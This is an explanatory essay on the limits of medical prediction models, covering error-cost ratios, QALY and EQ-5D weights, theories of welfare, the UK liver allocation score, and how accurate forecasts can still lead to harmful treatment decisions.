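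Clinicians know more about how delays affect patients, but they may give too much weight to errors they could be blamed for. Members of the public will bear the consequences as patients and taxpayers, but most have never seen how a crowded emergency department works. A public body could take evidence from both groups and publish its ratio, much as NICE published its 3% threshold for cancer referrals, so that people who disagreed would know what to argue against.

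Whoever writes the model's instructions may set the ratio without telling anyone, and a model that follows stated priorities more faithfully is also more useful to someone with bad ones. The ratios in the experiment included 1:10, at which a model should recommend hospital only when the risk is above 91%. An insurer that wanted fewer claims could put that ratio in a hidden instruction, and a customer typing in her symptoms would see only advice to stay at home. Yamin and colleagues recommend that a system without clear priorities ask for them or apply a stated default that puts safety first. That protects against carelessness, but people would need a right to see the instructions to protect themselves against such an insurer.

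### Whether people can state their weights

Few people could say how many times worse a missed emergency is than a needless trip to hospital. Medical decision analysis has methods for getting such numbers from people. One, the standard gamble, asks a patient to choose between living with an illness and accepting a treatment that might restore full health or kill her. The interviewer changes the odds until the patient can't decide, and those odds give the utility of living with the illness. The 2024 review warns that the answers depend on how the interviewer frames the questions, and that asking them takes too long for an ordinary appointment.

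Choosing between results may be easier than naming a ratio. For the 300 callers in the earlier example, a well-calibrated model could support either of these policies:

| Policy | Needless referrals | Missed emergencies |
|---|---|---|
| Refer the moderate and severe groups | 148 | 2 |
| Refer only the severe group | 60 | 14 |

The more cautious policy leads to 88 more needless referrals and 12 fewer missed emergencies. Anyone who prefers it is treating a missed emergency as at least 7.3 times as bad as a needless referral, even if they have never put a number on it. A committee could narrow down its ratio by making several choices like this. Its members might still contradict themselves, but they could see where and reconsider.

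A single ratio may also be too simple. It treats every missed emergency alike, although a one-day delay might kill a patient with a torn aorta and do little harm to one with mild asthma. The original test has four levels of urgency, each with three possible wrong answers, which makes 12 different errors. ChatGPT Health missed about half of the definite emergencies, but it also gave unnecessarily urgent advice in 65% of the requests where the patient could safely have stayed at home. This pattern is hard to explain as a general bias against sending people for care. It could reflect a weighting that treats clinic visits as cheap and emergency visits as expensive, or a tendency to choose the middle options. Clinicians who wanted to replace this pattern with their own priorities would have to state many more weights than one.

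### Whether the estimate can be free of values

The division of labour also assumes that the model's probability doesn't already reflect somebody's priorities. Rudner's argument gives one reason to doubt this, because people have to decide how much evidence is enough before they rely on an estimate. People can also build priorities into a model, without making them obvious, when they choose what it learns to predict.

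Even a simple medical estimate can involve values. Doctors use a formula to estimate kidney function from a blood test, and until 2021, guidelines recommended adjusting the result if the patient was Black. The adjustment was meant to bring the estimate closer to directly measured kidney function. Major hospitals began to challenge it in 2020, partly because it could delay Black patients' access to transplants. According to the 2024 review, a national task force eventually recommended a new formula without race, chosen to balance accuracy against fairness. Doctors who use the new formula therefore rely on a value judgement the task force had already made.

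Yamin and colleagues asked the models how likely it was that the patient needed emergency care, which raises a similar difficulty because the level of risk that warrants emergency care depends on how cautious one is. Suppose the physicians who labelled the cases thought that anyone with at least a 10% risk of respiratory failure needed the emergency department. They would label a patient with a 12% risk as a definite emergency, and a model that had learned their standard perfectly would give a probability of 100%. A clinic that applied its own 10:1 ratio to that figure would be adding its caution to the physicians'. A clinic that preferred 5:1 could not recover the 12% risk from the model's answer.

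A hospital can reduce this problem by asking the model about events instead of needs. It could ask for the probability that a patient will die or need intensive care within two days, then apply its own threshold. The model would not need instructions about costs, so its uneven response to them would no longer matter. Staff could also check the model's calibration against local records, but those records would contain little about pain, fear or lost independence, which some patients may mind more than a night in intensive care.

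## Whether welfare can be checked as death can

Hospital records show which patients died, but not how well life went for the survivors. Anyone checking a welfare forecast first has to choose what to measure, such as pain, independence or satisfaction with life. Supporters of the better forecaster want to treat welfare as another outcome that a model can learn to predict. Critics reply that a model can learn to predict only the chosen measure, and that nobody can look up whether that measure was the right one.

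### Years multiplied by weights

Health services dividing a budget often use the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which is a year of life multiplied by a weight for health. Full health has a weight of 1 and death a weight of 0, so four years at 0.5 count the same as two years in full health. NICE compares the extra cost of a new treatment with the extra QALYs it brings.

The weights usually start from a questionnaire called EQ-5D, in which patients rate their problems in five areas: mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. The newer version has five levels in each area, so there are 3,125 possible states of health. The patient's answers determine which state she is in, but the weight for that state comes from other people, who have imagined living in it. According to NICE's *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026), the weights should reflect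 the preferences of a representative sample of the UK public.

Researchers mostly obtain these preferences by a method called time trade-off. *Health-Related Quality of Life of Patients with Epidermolysis bullosa and Carers*, a study of a rare skin disease, describes the steps. An interviewer asks a person to choose between 10 years in some state of health, followed by death, and a shorter life of t years in full health. The interviewer varies t until the person values the two equally, and the weight of that state of health is then t / 10. Someone who thinks 7 healthy years are as good as 10 years with severe arthritis gives severe arthritis a weight of 0.7.

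Some people would rather die at once than spend 10 years in the health state. As *Is episodic future thinking effective in mitigating the influence of time preference* explains, the interviewer then adds 10 years of full health before the 10 years in that state. If the person thinks the 20 years are only as good as 6 years of full health, the bad years have cancelled out 4 of the healthy ones, and the state's weight is (6 − 10) / 10 = −0.4.

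The standard gamble uses the risk of a treatment that could cure or kill the patient instead of time. If she can't decide when the chance of full health is p, and she follows expected utility theory, staying ill and taking the treatment must have equal utility:

U(illness) = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

A patient who would accept a risk of death of up to 15%, but no more, therefore gives her illness a weight of 0.85.

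The time trade-off and the standard gamble can give different weights for the same person and illness. People often care less about distant years than near ones, so they give up the last years of life more readily, which lowers the time trade-off weight. People who hate gambling with their lives demand a very high chance of success, which raises the standard gamble weight. No further fact about the illness would establish which weight is correct. *Study protocol for valuing EQ-5D-3L and EORTC-8D health states* reports that most EQ-5D valuations since 1995 have used time trade-off, and cites research that found it easier to use with the general public.

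Rowen, Mukuria and Nathan (2026) produced the newest British weights in *A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L*, using time trade-off in interviews with 1,200 adults. According to a summary of the study, *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L*, each person valued 10 states. Together they valued 102 states, and a statistical model supplied weights for the other 3,000 or so. The worst state has a weight of −0.567.

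Life satisfaction is much simpler to measure. Researchers ask people how satisfied they are with their lives as a whole, often on a scale from 0 to 10, and use the number they give, which doesn't depend on anyone else's preferences. But *Hidden low wellbeing among high-achieving students*, which relies on one such question, warns against treating the answer as a comprehensive measure of wellbeing.

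### Three accounts of a good life

Philosophers often sort theories of welfare into three kinds, as Derek Parfit did. Hedonists think a life goes well for someone to the extent that it contains pleasure and lacks suffering. Desire theorists think it goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. Objective-list theorists think certain things, such as knowledge, friendship and achievement, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them.

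Two women each live for ten years after a stroke. Vera is in pain most days, but she finishes the history of her town she has wanted to write for decades. Olive lives comfortably in a care home and enjoys the food, the music and her friends. She had badly wanted to live in her own house and finish a book, but did neither. A hedonist would say that Olive had the better ten years. A desire theorist would say that Vera did, and an objective-list theorist would probably agree because of what Vera learned and achieved.

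Suppose instead that Vera's great ambition was to copy out old telephone directories, and that she wanted this just as much. The desire theorist has no reason to change her answer, but the objective-list theorist may well switch to Olive, whose life at least contained friendship.

| | Hedonist | Desire theorist | Objective-list theorist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vera writes a history | Olive | Vera | Vera |
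| Vera copies directories | Olive | Vera | Olive |

The usual measures don't match any of these theories well. Life satisfaction is a judgement about one's life, and Vera could be satisfied with hers despite the pain. A hedonist would rather know how she felt from hour to hour. Time trade-off records preferences, which should suit a desire theorist, but the British weights come from people who were imagining the health state, most of whom were not living in it. The five areas of EQ-5D are a little like a short objective list, but they leave out friendship and knowledge. Vera's pain would lower her score, and her book would not raise it.

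A model could predict both women's EQ-5D answers and life satisfaction perfectly, and philosophers would still disagree about which of them had fared better.

### Imagining an illness and living with it

The weights also depend on who provides them. Wilson, Hansen and colleagues (2014), in *A comparison of injured patient and general population valuations*, call it a "near-universal finding" that patients mostly value their own health more highly than the public values the same EQ-5D state. The gap can be large. *Utility Values for Advanced Soft Tissue Sarcoma Health States* reports that the British public gave a weight of 0.30 to living with worsening soft tissue cancer. In a separate study, patients with worsening disease scored 0.56.

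Those two figures aren't strictly comparable. The public used time trade-off, while the patients filled in EQ-5D, and the patients' study recruited only people who had responded well to chemotherapy. Krabbe, Tromp and colleagues (2011), in *Are patients' judgments of health status really different from the general population?*, suspect that differences in method explain most of the gaps researchers have found.

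*Comparison of General Population, Patient, and Carer Utility Values* describes a meta-analysis that supports part of this suspicion. When patients and the public both valued hypothetical states, their answers were almost identical on average, and with time trade-off the patients gave lower values. Patients gave higher values when they rated their own health and the public rated an imagined state. So the gap may depend less on being a patient than on whether the rater is living in the state or reading a description of it. People who live with an illness often adapt to it, and healthy people tend not to allow for this when they imagine being ill.

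People have long disagreed about whose valuation should count, the public's or that of people with the condition. *Whom should we ask?* found 82 papers with arguments for one side or the other. *Estimating a social value set for EQ-5D-5L in Sweden* describes two official positions. The EuroQol Group, which developed EQ-5D, supports using the public's values because taxpayers pay for health services. The Swedish agency that assesses treatments prefers the values of people with the condition, because they know it best and because it thinks the weights should reflect how people adapt to their condition.

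The argument from adaptation is less straightforward than it looks. A man who can no longer walk may say that his life is going well because he has found new things to enjoy, or because he has stopped hoping for the things he lost. A hedonist would count both as improvements if the man feels equally good in each case. An objective-list theorist might count only the first. The taxpayer argument also has a gap, since paying for a service may entitle people to decide how to share it out without making them good judges of what an illness is like.

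The higher weights patients give their own health don't always help them get treatment. Suppose a health service can afford only one of two equally expensive drugs for the soft tissue cancer. Drug A gives patients an extra year of life, but with the disease still getting worse. Drug B doesn't extend life, but it replaces 18 months of worsening disease with 18 months of complete response, meaning that the signs of the cancer disappear. The public gave complete response a weight of 0.60. Patients in the separate study gave an average score of 0.69, with little variation between health states, so suppose that patients would give complete response 0.70.

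| | Public's weights | Patients' weights |
|---|---|---|
| Disease getting worse | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| Complete response | 0.60 | 0.70 (assumed) |
| QALYs from drug A | 1 × 0.30 = 0.30 | 1 × 0.56 = 0.56 |
| QALYs from drug B | 1.5 × (0.60 − 0.30) = 0.45 | 1.5 × (0.70 − 0.56) = 0.21 |

The service would fund drug B if it used the public's weights and drug A if it used the patients'. Both columns use the same forecasts of what each drug will do. A higher weight for being ill makes extra time with the illness more valuable, but it also leaves less to gain from treating the symptoms. Patients whose drug relieves symptoms without extending life could therefore lose out because other patients have coped well.

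### New weights for old decisions

England is about to make a change with much the same effect. ABPI's *NICE has updated how it values quality of life* (2026), from the drug industry's trade body, reports that in August 2026 NICE confirmed it would adopt the new British weights. The old ones date from interviews in 1993. Members of the public supplied both sets, but the new weights are generally higher and closer together, like the patients' weights in the cancer example.

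*Switching From EQ-5D-3L to EQ-5D-5L in England* (Biz, Hernández Alava and Wailoo, 2026) recalculated 39 earlier NICE decisions with the new weights, leaving the rest of each model unchanged. In the 17 decisions about cancer treatments, the QALY gain rose by 12.5% on average. In the 11 about non-cancer treatments that improve life without extending it, including treatments for migraine, ulcerative colitis and psoriasis, the gain fell by 37.5% and the cost of each extra QALY rose by 61.4%. The new weights go with a newer version of the questionnaire, so part of the change comes from how people describe their health and part from how they value it.

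NICE acknowledges that some people with chronic and disabling conditions could lose out under the new weights, but defends the weights as a more accurate picture of what matters to people today. Surveys can test that claim, but not whether the preferences of mostly healthy people should determine how much relief from migraine is worth. NICE committees already multiply the QALY gains from some treatments for severe conditions by 1.2 or 1.7, and no survey of patients' health could show that 1.7 was the correct number.

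### Predicting how people rate their lives

Once someone has chosen a measure, researchers can test how well a model predicts it. Oparina, Kaiser and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning in the prediction of human wellbeing*, tried this with life satisfaction, using surveys of more than a million people in Germany, Britain and the United States. They reported the share of variance explained, or R², for people whom the models had not seen before:

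R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared differences from the average)

An R² of 0 means the predictions are no better than guessing the average for everyone, and 1 means they are perfect. The table compares ordinary regression with gradient boosting, the best of the machine learning methods tested. The "usual facts" include age, sex, health, income and employment. "All facts" means everything in the survey except direct questions about wellbeing and mental health.

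| Survey | Usual facts: regression | Usual facts: boosting | All facts: regression | All facts: boosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Britain | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| United States | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.28 |

More information about each person helped far more than a better method did. Oparina and her colleagues think an R² of about 0.30 is the most anyone can achieve for individuals with survey data. If people's answers typically differ from the average by 2 points, an R² of 0.30 means the predictions typically miss by about 1.7. *Identifying the top predictors of student well-being across cultures* reported a similar figure, with a model that explained 33.6% of the variance in students' life satisfaction.

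Welfare is harder to check than death partly because people asked about their welfare don't always give the same answer. Oparina and colleagues estimate, from earlier studies that asked the same people twice, that an R² of 0.30 is about half of what a perfect predictor could achieve. Forecasts of death have done better, partly because what a death register records doesn't depend on the patient's mood that day.

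Forecasts of how patients will rate their own health after treatment have had mixed results. *Predicting patient reported outcome measures* (Balch, Chatham and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 68 studies, most of them about surgery on joints or the spine. The studies' best AUROCs ranged from 0.42 (worse than chance) to 0.94, with a median of 0.77. Where researchers checked which facts mattered most to the forecast, the patient's own ratings before treatment came first or second. Only one study tested its model on patients from elsewhere. In 20 studies, the researchers made a value judgement before training the model, by deciding how much improvement in a patient's ratings was enough to count as a success.

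Balch and his colleagues hope that such forecasts could support a patient preference predictor. They argue that if a model could predict how a patient would rate her life after a treatment, it could also predict whether she would want the treatment. This assumes that people want whatever they would later rate highly. The retired teacher with dementia is a counterexample. She enjoyed her grandson's visits, but she had always said she would refuse antibiotics in that condition. Perfect forecasts of her ratings and of her earlier wishes would have supported opposite decisions about treatment.

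### Language models and other people's lives

*Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025) gave four language models facts about people from a survey of 64,000 respondents in 64 countries, and had them predict each person's life satisfaction. The models had been trained on a lot of writing about what makes people happy or miserable, but they predicted less accurately than ordinary regression. They missed by 1.57 to 1.80 points on average, while the regression missed by 1.37. The regression had the advantage of learning from other people in the same survey. All four models were also fairly small, and newer ones may do better.

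The language models' predictions were least accurate for the least satisfied people, whom a health service would most want to find. The models overestimated how much poor health and unemployment lower satisfaction, and underestimated the effect of income and of feeling free to run one's own life. They also underestimated the differences between countries. After adjustment for people's circumstances, the real differences spanned about three points, but the models' predictions mostly stayed within a range of one point.

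The models' mistake about poor health resembles one that healthy people seem to make when they imagine being ill. The models may have learned it from text written by people imagining illness, although the study didn't test this. To test whether the models rely on similar wording, the researchers showed them invented findings, for example that listening to unicorn voices makes people more satisfied and having a dinosaur companion makes them less so. Three of the four models then adjusted their predictions for new phrases according to how closely the wording resembled each finding.

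A more recent model did better at a different task. Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, wrote life stories that varied in income, age at death, health and work, and asked about 3,000 Americans which of two lives they would prefer for themselves. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 the same pairs to choose between. The survey results weren't public at the time, so the model could not have learned them.

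Two people given the same pair of stories agreed 61% of the time. GPT-5.4 agreed with a randomly chosen person about 66% of the time when it answered immediately, and about 68% when it could reason first. After allowing for people's inconsistency, Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that GPT-5.4 identified the majority's real preference in 86% to 92% of pairs. They also estimate that, on average, 20% of people really prefer the other life, so a model that always sided with the majority would misjudge what these people prefer.

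GPT-5.4 predicted people's choices better when it reasoned first than when it answered at once, but it was worse at recovering the weights behind those choices. When it answered at once, its answers gave a longer life about 45% more weight relative to income than people did, a difference that could be due to chance. When it reasoned first, they gave a longer life more than twice as much weight as people did. A health service that picked the setting that best predicted choices would therefore have got a worse estimate of how people trade years of life against other things.

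Predicting one patient's choices also takes a fair amount of information about her. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, GPT-4 was 53% accurate with synthetic patients, little better than a coin toss, after seeing five of a patient's earlier answers. Its accuracy rose to 64% after ten answers and then levelled off.

### A good score on a chosen measure

Supporters of better prediction can reply that disputes about measures often make no difference. A hip operation that relieves pain, lets a patient walk and makes her more satisfied with life is an improvement on almost any theory of welfare, and a model that predicts any one of these outcomes will help her surgeon. There is also good evidence that people's answers about their wellbeing contain real information about their lives. Oparina and colleagues point out that these answers fit with objective outcomes and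 predict people's later behaviour better than many standard social science variables do.

The fact that people's answers about life satisfaction predict their behaviour isn't evidence that the answers measure welfare itself. Income also predicts behaviour, and few people think income is what makes a life good. The distinction matters most when someone uses a measure as a target. Suppose a hospital chose treatments by predicted life satisfaction, and a course that taught patients to expect less raised their scores more than an operation that would let them walk again. A model that recommended the course would be applying the hospital's criterion correctly. Whether the recommendation served the patients would depend on whether satisfaction was the right aim, which more accurate predictions could not settle.

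People could not check a superintelligence's theory of welfare against outcomes in the way they can check a forecast of death. They would have to assess its arguments, as they already do with philosophers' arguments. This would be true even if, as some may hope, high intelligence brought moral insight and the superintelligence discovered the true theory.

The difficulty of checking welfare makes more work for those who want people to set the priorities. A committee would have to decide which measure to use, whose valuations to use, and how much worse one error is than another. It could make this easier by asking models for separate forecasts of survival, pain, mobility and mood rather than a single total. People who disagreed about the weights could still use the same forecasts and see whether their disagreement changed the choice of treatment.

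### Whether people are better placed

Doctors can't check welfare directly either. A surgeon who thinks an operation went well relies on some measure, such as how far the patient can walk, though she may never have stated it. If the lack of an agreed measure disqualified models from making welfare judgements, it would disqualify her too. The experiment with life stories gives this reply some support, since GPT-5.4 predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. Even the same person, shown the same pair of stories four weeks later, chose the same life only 74% of the time.

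A formula also has the advantage that people can inspect its weights. Biz and her colleagues could recalculate 39 decisions with new weights and show which patients would lose. Nobody can do that with a surgeon's general impression of how her patients are doing.

This reply works well against doctors and relatives, but less well against the patient herself. Everyone else is trying to predict her own account of how she is doing. She can misremember last month or adapt to a condition she once dreaded, and she may give a different answer on a better day. But if a model's judgement differed from her account, we would need another measure of her welfare to show that she was mistaken, and someone would have to justify using that measure in place of her own view.

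## Whether accurate forecasts lead to better decisions

An accurate model can lead a hospital to make worse decisions than before, because people often mistake a forecast of one thing for a forecast of another. This is consistent with Good's theorem, under which free evidence never lowers the expected utility of someone who uses it correctly, since using a forecast correctly requires knowing exactly what it predicts. Most comparisons of models with doctors and nurses can't reveal such mistakes, because they only measure whose predictions were more accurate.

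### Cost as a stand-in for need

Many American health systems offer extra help, such as a dedicated nurse and easier appointments, to patients with complex illnesses. Places are limited, so software ranks patients by risk. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines one widely used ranking program. The program covers about 70 million patients a year, according to SCAN Health Plan's *Dissecting algorithmic bias*.

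They compared the program's scores with the records of about 6,000 Black and 43,500 White primary care patients at a large teaching hospital. Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. At the cut-off for automatic referral to the extra help, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients. If the scores had measured need, the two groups would have been about equally ill at the same score.

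The program did not use race. The problem was its outcome label, the recorded quantity that a model learns to predict, which in this case was the cost of each patient's care. The program predicted cost accurately, but the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients because Black patients had worse access to care. Someone who can't take time off work to see a doctor costs less than someone with the same heart disease who goes every month. A program that predicted cost perfectly would therefore rank the first patient as needing less help.

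To estimate the effect, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. They also trained new models on the same records with different labels. With cost as the label, 14.1% of the highest-risk group were Black, and with the number of active chronic conditions as the label, 26.7% were. The 46.5% figure therefore overstates the effect of changing the label. The increase from changing the label was smaller, probably because the new model had to forecast illness, while the simulation used the illnesses patients turned out to have.

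A better label helped a good deal with this problem, but a more accurate forecast of cost would not have fixed it. Choosing the label still takes judgement. A count of chronic conditions leaves out undiagnosed illnesses, which are probably more common among people who rarely see a doctor. Using that count also equates need with illness, although the sickest patients may not be the ones an extra nurse would help most.

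### Five years of survival

The UK's system for sharing out donated livers does try to predict who would be helped most. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*, the aim since 2018 has been to place each liver with the patient most likely to benefit from it. *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* describes the two models involved. One forecasts how long patients survive on the waiting list, and the other how long they survive after a transplant. For most patients, the Transplant Benefit Score combines the two roughly as follows:

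Benefit = expected days alive in the next five years with this liver − expected days alive in the next five years without it

The patient with the highest score gets the first offer. The British Liver Trust, a patient charity, says the health service considered three goals for the scheme: helping the sickest patients first (need), getting the most years of life out of each liver (utility), and adding the most life compared with no transplant (benefit). Ranking patients by each goal would put a different person first, so the scheme can't give all three equal weight.

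The choice of five years matters as much as the choice of goal. Suppose Leila, who is 30, would live 2.5 years without a transplant and 30 years with one. Frank, who is 64, would live six months without a transplant and 12 years with one. Only one liver is available, and everyone knows these figures for certain.

| Rule | Leila | Frank | Who gets the liver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need: time left without a transplant | 2.5 years | 0.5 years | Frank |
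| Utility: time alive after a transplant | 30 years | 12 years | Leila |
| Benefit over five years | 5 − 2.5 = 2.5 years | 5 − 0.5 = 4.5 years | Frank |
| Benefit over a lifetime | 30 − 2.5 = 27.5 years | 12 − 0.5 = 11.5 years | Leila |

Frank ranks first under any time horizon shorter than 14 years. A five-year score leaves out 25 of the 30 years Leila would live after her transplant, but only 7 of Frank's 12.

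The real score works in much the same way. For patients aged 60 or over at the Scottish transplant unit in Edinburgh, it typically predicted 263 days of survival without a transplant and 1,599 days with one. For patients aged 25 to 49, it predicted 861 days without and 1,573 with. Both predictions with a transplant are close to the five-year maximum of 1,826 days. The groups differ in how long they were predicted to survive without one, so the older patients' typical score was nearly twice the younger patients'. Yet the two groups were equally ill on the usual scales of liver disease.

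The five-year horizon has a reasonable defence. If another liver arrives within two years, giving the first one to Frank saves both patients, while giving it to Leila leaves Frank to die. Forecasts also become less reliable over longer periods. But the defence depends on Leila getting a later liver. In *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, Narayanan, Wang and colleagues argue that some younger patients seem unable to get a transplant however ill they become.

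The gap in waiting times between younger and older patients widened, consistent with the arithmetic. Before the scheme, patients aged 26 to 39 could expect to wait 172 days, about 40 days longer than patients over 60, according to Social Care Today's *Liver transplant waiting list limbo enforced on young people*. BBC's *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants* later put the gap at 156 days. NHS Blood and Transplant told the BBC that it has to make difficult decisions and that the system saves lives.

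The evidence on lives saved is mixed. Deaths on the waiting list fell during the scheme's first two years, and survival after transplant did not get worse. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, which covers the period up to September 2025, shows that before the scheme, 10% to 11% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. Since then, the yearly figure has ranged from 6% to 12%. The pandemic disrupted several of those years, and a before-and-after comparison can't separate the score's effect from other changes.

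In 2025, a committee finished reviewing the scheme. In PSC Support's *Public NLOS Review Joint Patient Response* (2025), patient charities had asked it to reconsider how the score weights age. PSC is a bile duct disease often diagnosed in people in their twenties and thirties. In *NLOS*, its statement on the draft review, PSC Support welcomes recommendations for a simpler score based on need, a right of appeal, and an end to using age as an unadjusted variable. The draft also proposed counting quality of life, while accepting that good tools to measure it are lacking. In December 2025, Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the work was moving into implementation. In July 2026, the official description of the scheme still featured the Transplant Benefit Score.

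Doctors still choose who receives some livers. When a donor dies because their heart has stopped, the nearest transplant centre decides who gets the liver. PSC Support calls this a lifeline for some patients, because doctors can give these livers to people whom the national score disadvantages.

Better forecasts would solve part of the problem. The records of people on the waiting list are biased and often short, so the score may misjudge how long younger patients would survive without a transplant. But Leila ranked below Frank even with perfect forecasts. Extending the horizon, or ranking patients by the severity of their disease, would change who comes first, and somebody has to decide whether to make either change.

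### Low risk because of treatment

The liver score at least forecasts what would happen both with and without treatment. An ordinary risk model forecasts only what will happen to a patient under the care such patients usually get. In a well-known case from the 1990s, American researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. One model consisted of rules that people could read, including a rule that asthma lowered a patient's risk of death.

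Rich Caruana and colleagues explained in 2015 why pneumonia patients with asthma really did die less often than other pneumonia patients. Hospitals knew that pneumonia was especially dangerous for people with asthma and usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the treatment more than offset the added danger.

Suppose that 10 of every 100 pneumonia patients without asthma die with ordinary care. Of every 100 with asthma, 5 die in intensive care, but 25 would die with ordinary care. A model trained on hospital records will predict a risk of 10% for the first group and 5% for the second. Both figures are correct, and testing the model on more patients from the same hospitals would confirm them. If a hospital then sent home the patients with the lowest predicted risk, it would start with the asthma patients, and at least 20 more of every 100 would probably die.

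To decide who should get intensive care, the hospital needs a different quantity:

Benefit of treatment = P(death without the treatment) − P(death with the treatment)

This is 20 percentage points for the asthma patients in the example, although their recorded risk is the lowest. Risk and benefit sometimes rise together, as when a drug lowers everyone's risk by the same proportion. But a patient can also be very likely to die and gain nothing from treatment, because no available treatment affects their illness.

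More records of the same kind would not correct this mistake, because they would include hardly any asthma patients who had ordinary care. Researchers would have to find a fair comparison group or run a trial, and no ethical trial would withhold intensive care from patients who doctors already know need it. The researchers caught the error because they could read the rule and check it against expert knowledge. They decided against using a more accurate neural network, which might have learned the same pattern, or others like it, without anyone being able to see them. This supports the view Holm defends, because passing every test of accuracy would not have made the model safe to use.

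### Forecasts that come true because people act on them

Patients can also lose care because a model predicts that they will do badly. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer. Because the side effects are unpleasant, the hospital decides to treat only the patients who a model predicts will live longest. The model predicts survival from how fast the tumour is growing, and patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy. The patients who were benefiting from radiotherapy therefore lose it, while the hospital keeps giving it to patients it doesn't help.

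Here is the example with invented numbers, for 100 patients with each kind of tumour:

| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing: alive after six months | 90 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Fast-growing: alive after six months | 40 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Total deaths | 70 | 100 |
| Model's AUROC | 0.77 | 0.90 |

When a model sorts patients into only two groups, its AUROC is the average of the share of survivors who were in the group with the better forecast and the share of deaths that were in the group with the worse one. Before the new policy, these shares were 90 of 130 survivors and 60 of 70 deaths, which gives an AUROC of 0.77. Afterwards, both shares are 90 of 100, which gives an AUROC of 0.90. The policy causes 30 more deaths, but a hospital that monitored only the AUROC would conclude that the model had improved.

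The paper proves that this can happen widely. Its theorem covers a hospital that used to treat either everyone or no one and now uses a model to treat only patients whose predicted chance of an outcome is above a threshold. If that outcome is survival and the treatment never reduces anyone's chance of it, the model's AUROC cannot fall after the change. If the hospital used to treat everyone, patients who lose a treatment that would have helped them are worse off. Both conclusions hold however accurate the model was on the old records. In simulations with treatments that helped on average, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful policies under which the AUROC rose by more than 0.1, without assuming extreme treatment effects.

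Good policies can make a model look bad in the same way. Suppose nobody receives a preventive drug, and 40 of 100 high-risk patients have heart attacks, compared with 10 of 100 low-risk patients. The model's AUROC is 0.70. If doctors give the drug to the high-risk group and its heart attacks fall to 10, the AUROC drops to 0.5, no better than chance. A manager might then switch off a model that had just prevented 30 heart attacks. What a change in the AUROC means depends on what the hospital did before and whom it now treats:

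| Who gets treated now | Earlier policy | If the AUROC rises | If the AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients at high risk of a bad outcome | Treat no one | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Patients at high risk of a bad outcome | Treat everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients with a good outlook | Treat no one | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients with a good outlook | Treat everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |

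Checking calibration would have warned the radiotherapy hospital. Its model predicted that 40% of patients with fast-growing tumours would survive, but only 10% did. The successful heart attack model is also miscalibrated, however, so poor calibration shows that something changed, but not whether patients gained or lost. The paper also proves that if a model is calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it, then using it made no difference to outcomes. Either nobody's treatment changed, or it changed only for patients whom the treatment didn't affect.

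Re-estimating the model on recent outcomes, the usual remedy for poor calibration, would hide the harm here. The updated model would predict 10% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, which would match the records, and its AUROC would still be 0.90, so the 30 extra deaths would look like a normal result of the disease.

The theorem assumes two kinds of patients and an earlier policy that treated them all alike, which is simpler than real hospital practice. The radiotherapy case is hypothetical. Still, van Amsterdam and colleagues point out that doctors use prognostic scores for small cell lung cancer to avoid over-treating patients with a poor outlook. In intensive care, some patients with severe brain injuries die after doctors and relatives decide to stop treatment because recovery seems unlikely. Their records don't show whether they would have recovered with more time, and a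 model trained on many such records will learn to predict death for similar patients.

The hospital needed forecasts of survival with and without radiotherapy. A more accurate forecast of survival under the old policy would not have saved the patients with fast-growing tumours. Regulators in the United States and Europe have called for monitoring of medical AI after approval, but van Amsterdam and colleagues found that the regulators' plans mostly concern predictive performance. The researchers recommend randomly giving some clinicians access to a model and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of other clinicians' patients.

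### Trials that measured what happened to patients

Christopher Manz and colleagues published a trial of this sort in 2020. A model estimated the risk of death within six months for cancer patients at nine clinics in a Pennsylvania health system. Clinicians received a weekly list of up to six high-risk patients with upcoming appointments, a comparison of how often they and their colleagues talked to patients about goals and wishes, and a text message on the day of the appointment. The clinics started receiving these prompts at different times, in random order, so the researchers could compare clinics that had them with clinics still waiting.

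The trial included 78 clinicians and 14,607 patients. At appointments with high-risk patients, clinicians had these conversations 3.6% of the time without the prompts and 15.2% of the time with them. A longer follow-up, published in 2023, covered patients who died. The share who received cancer drugs near the end of life was 10.4% without the prompts and 7.5% with them. The researchers found no effect on hospice use, intensive care near the end of life or deaths in hospital.

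The trial shows that the whole package changed what clinicians did, but not how much the forecast contributed. Text messages about patients chosen by a simpler rule might have worked nearly as well. Less chemotherapy also doesn't prove that patients got the care they wanted. Some may have chosen to stop after an honest conversation, while others may have stopped because their doctor was less hopeful after seeing the forecast. Asking patients or their families would help distinguish these cases.

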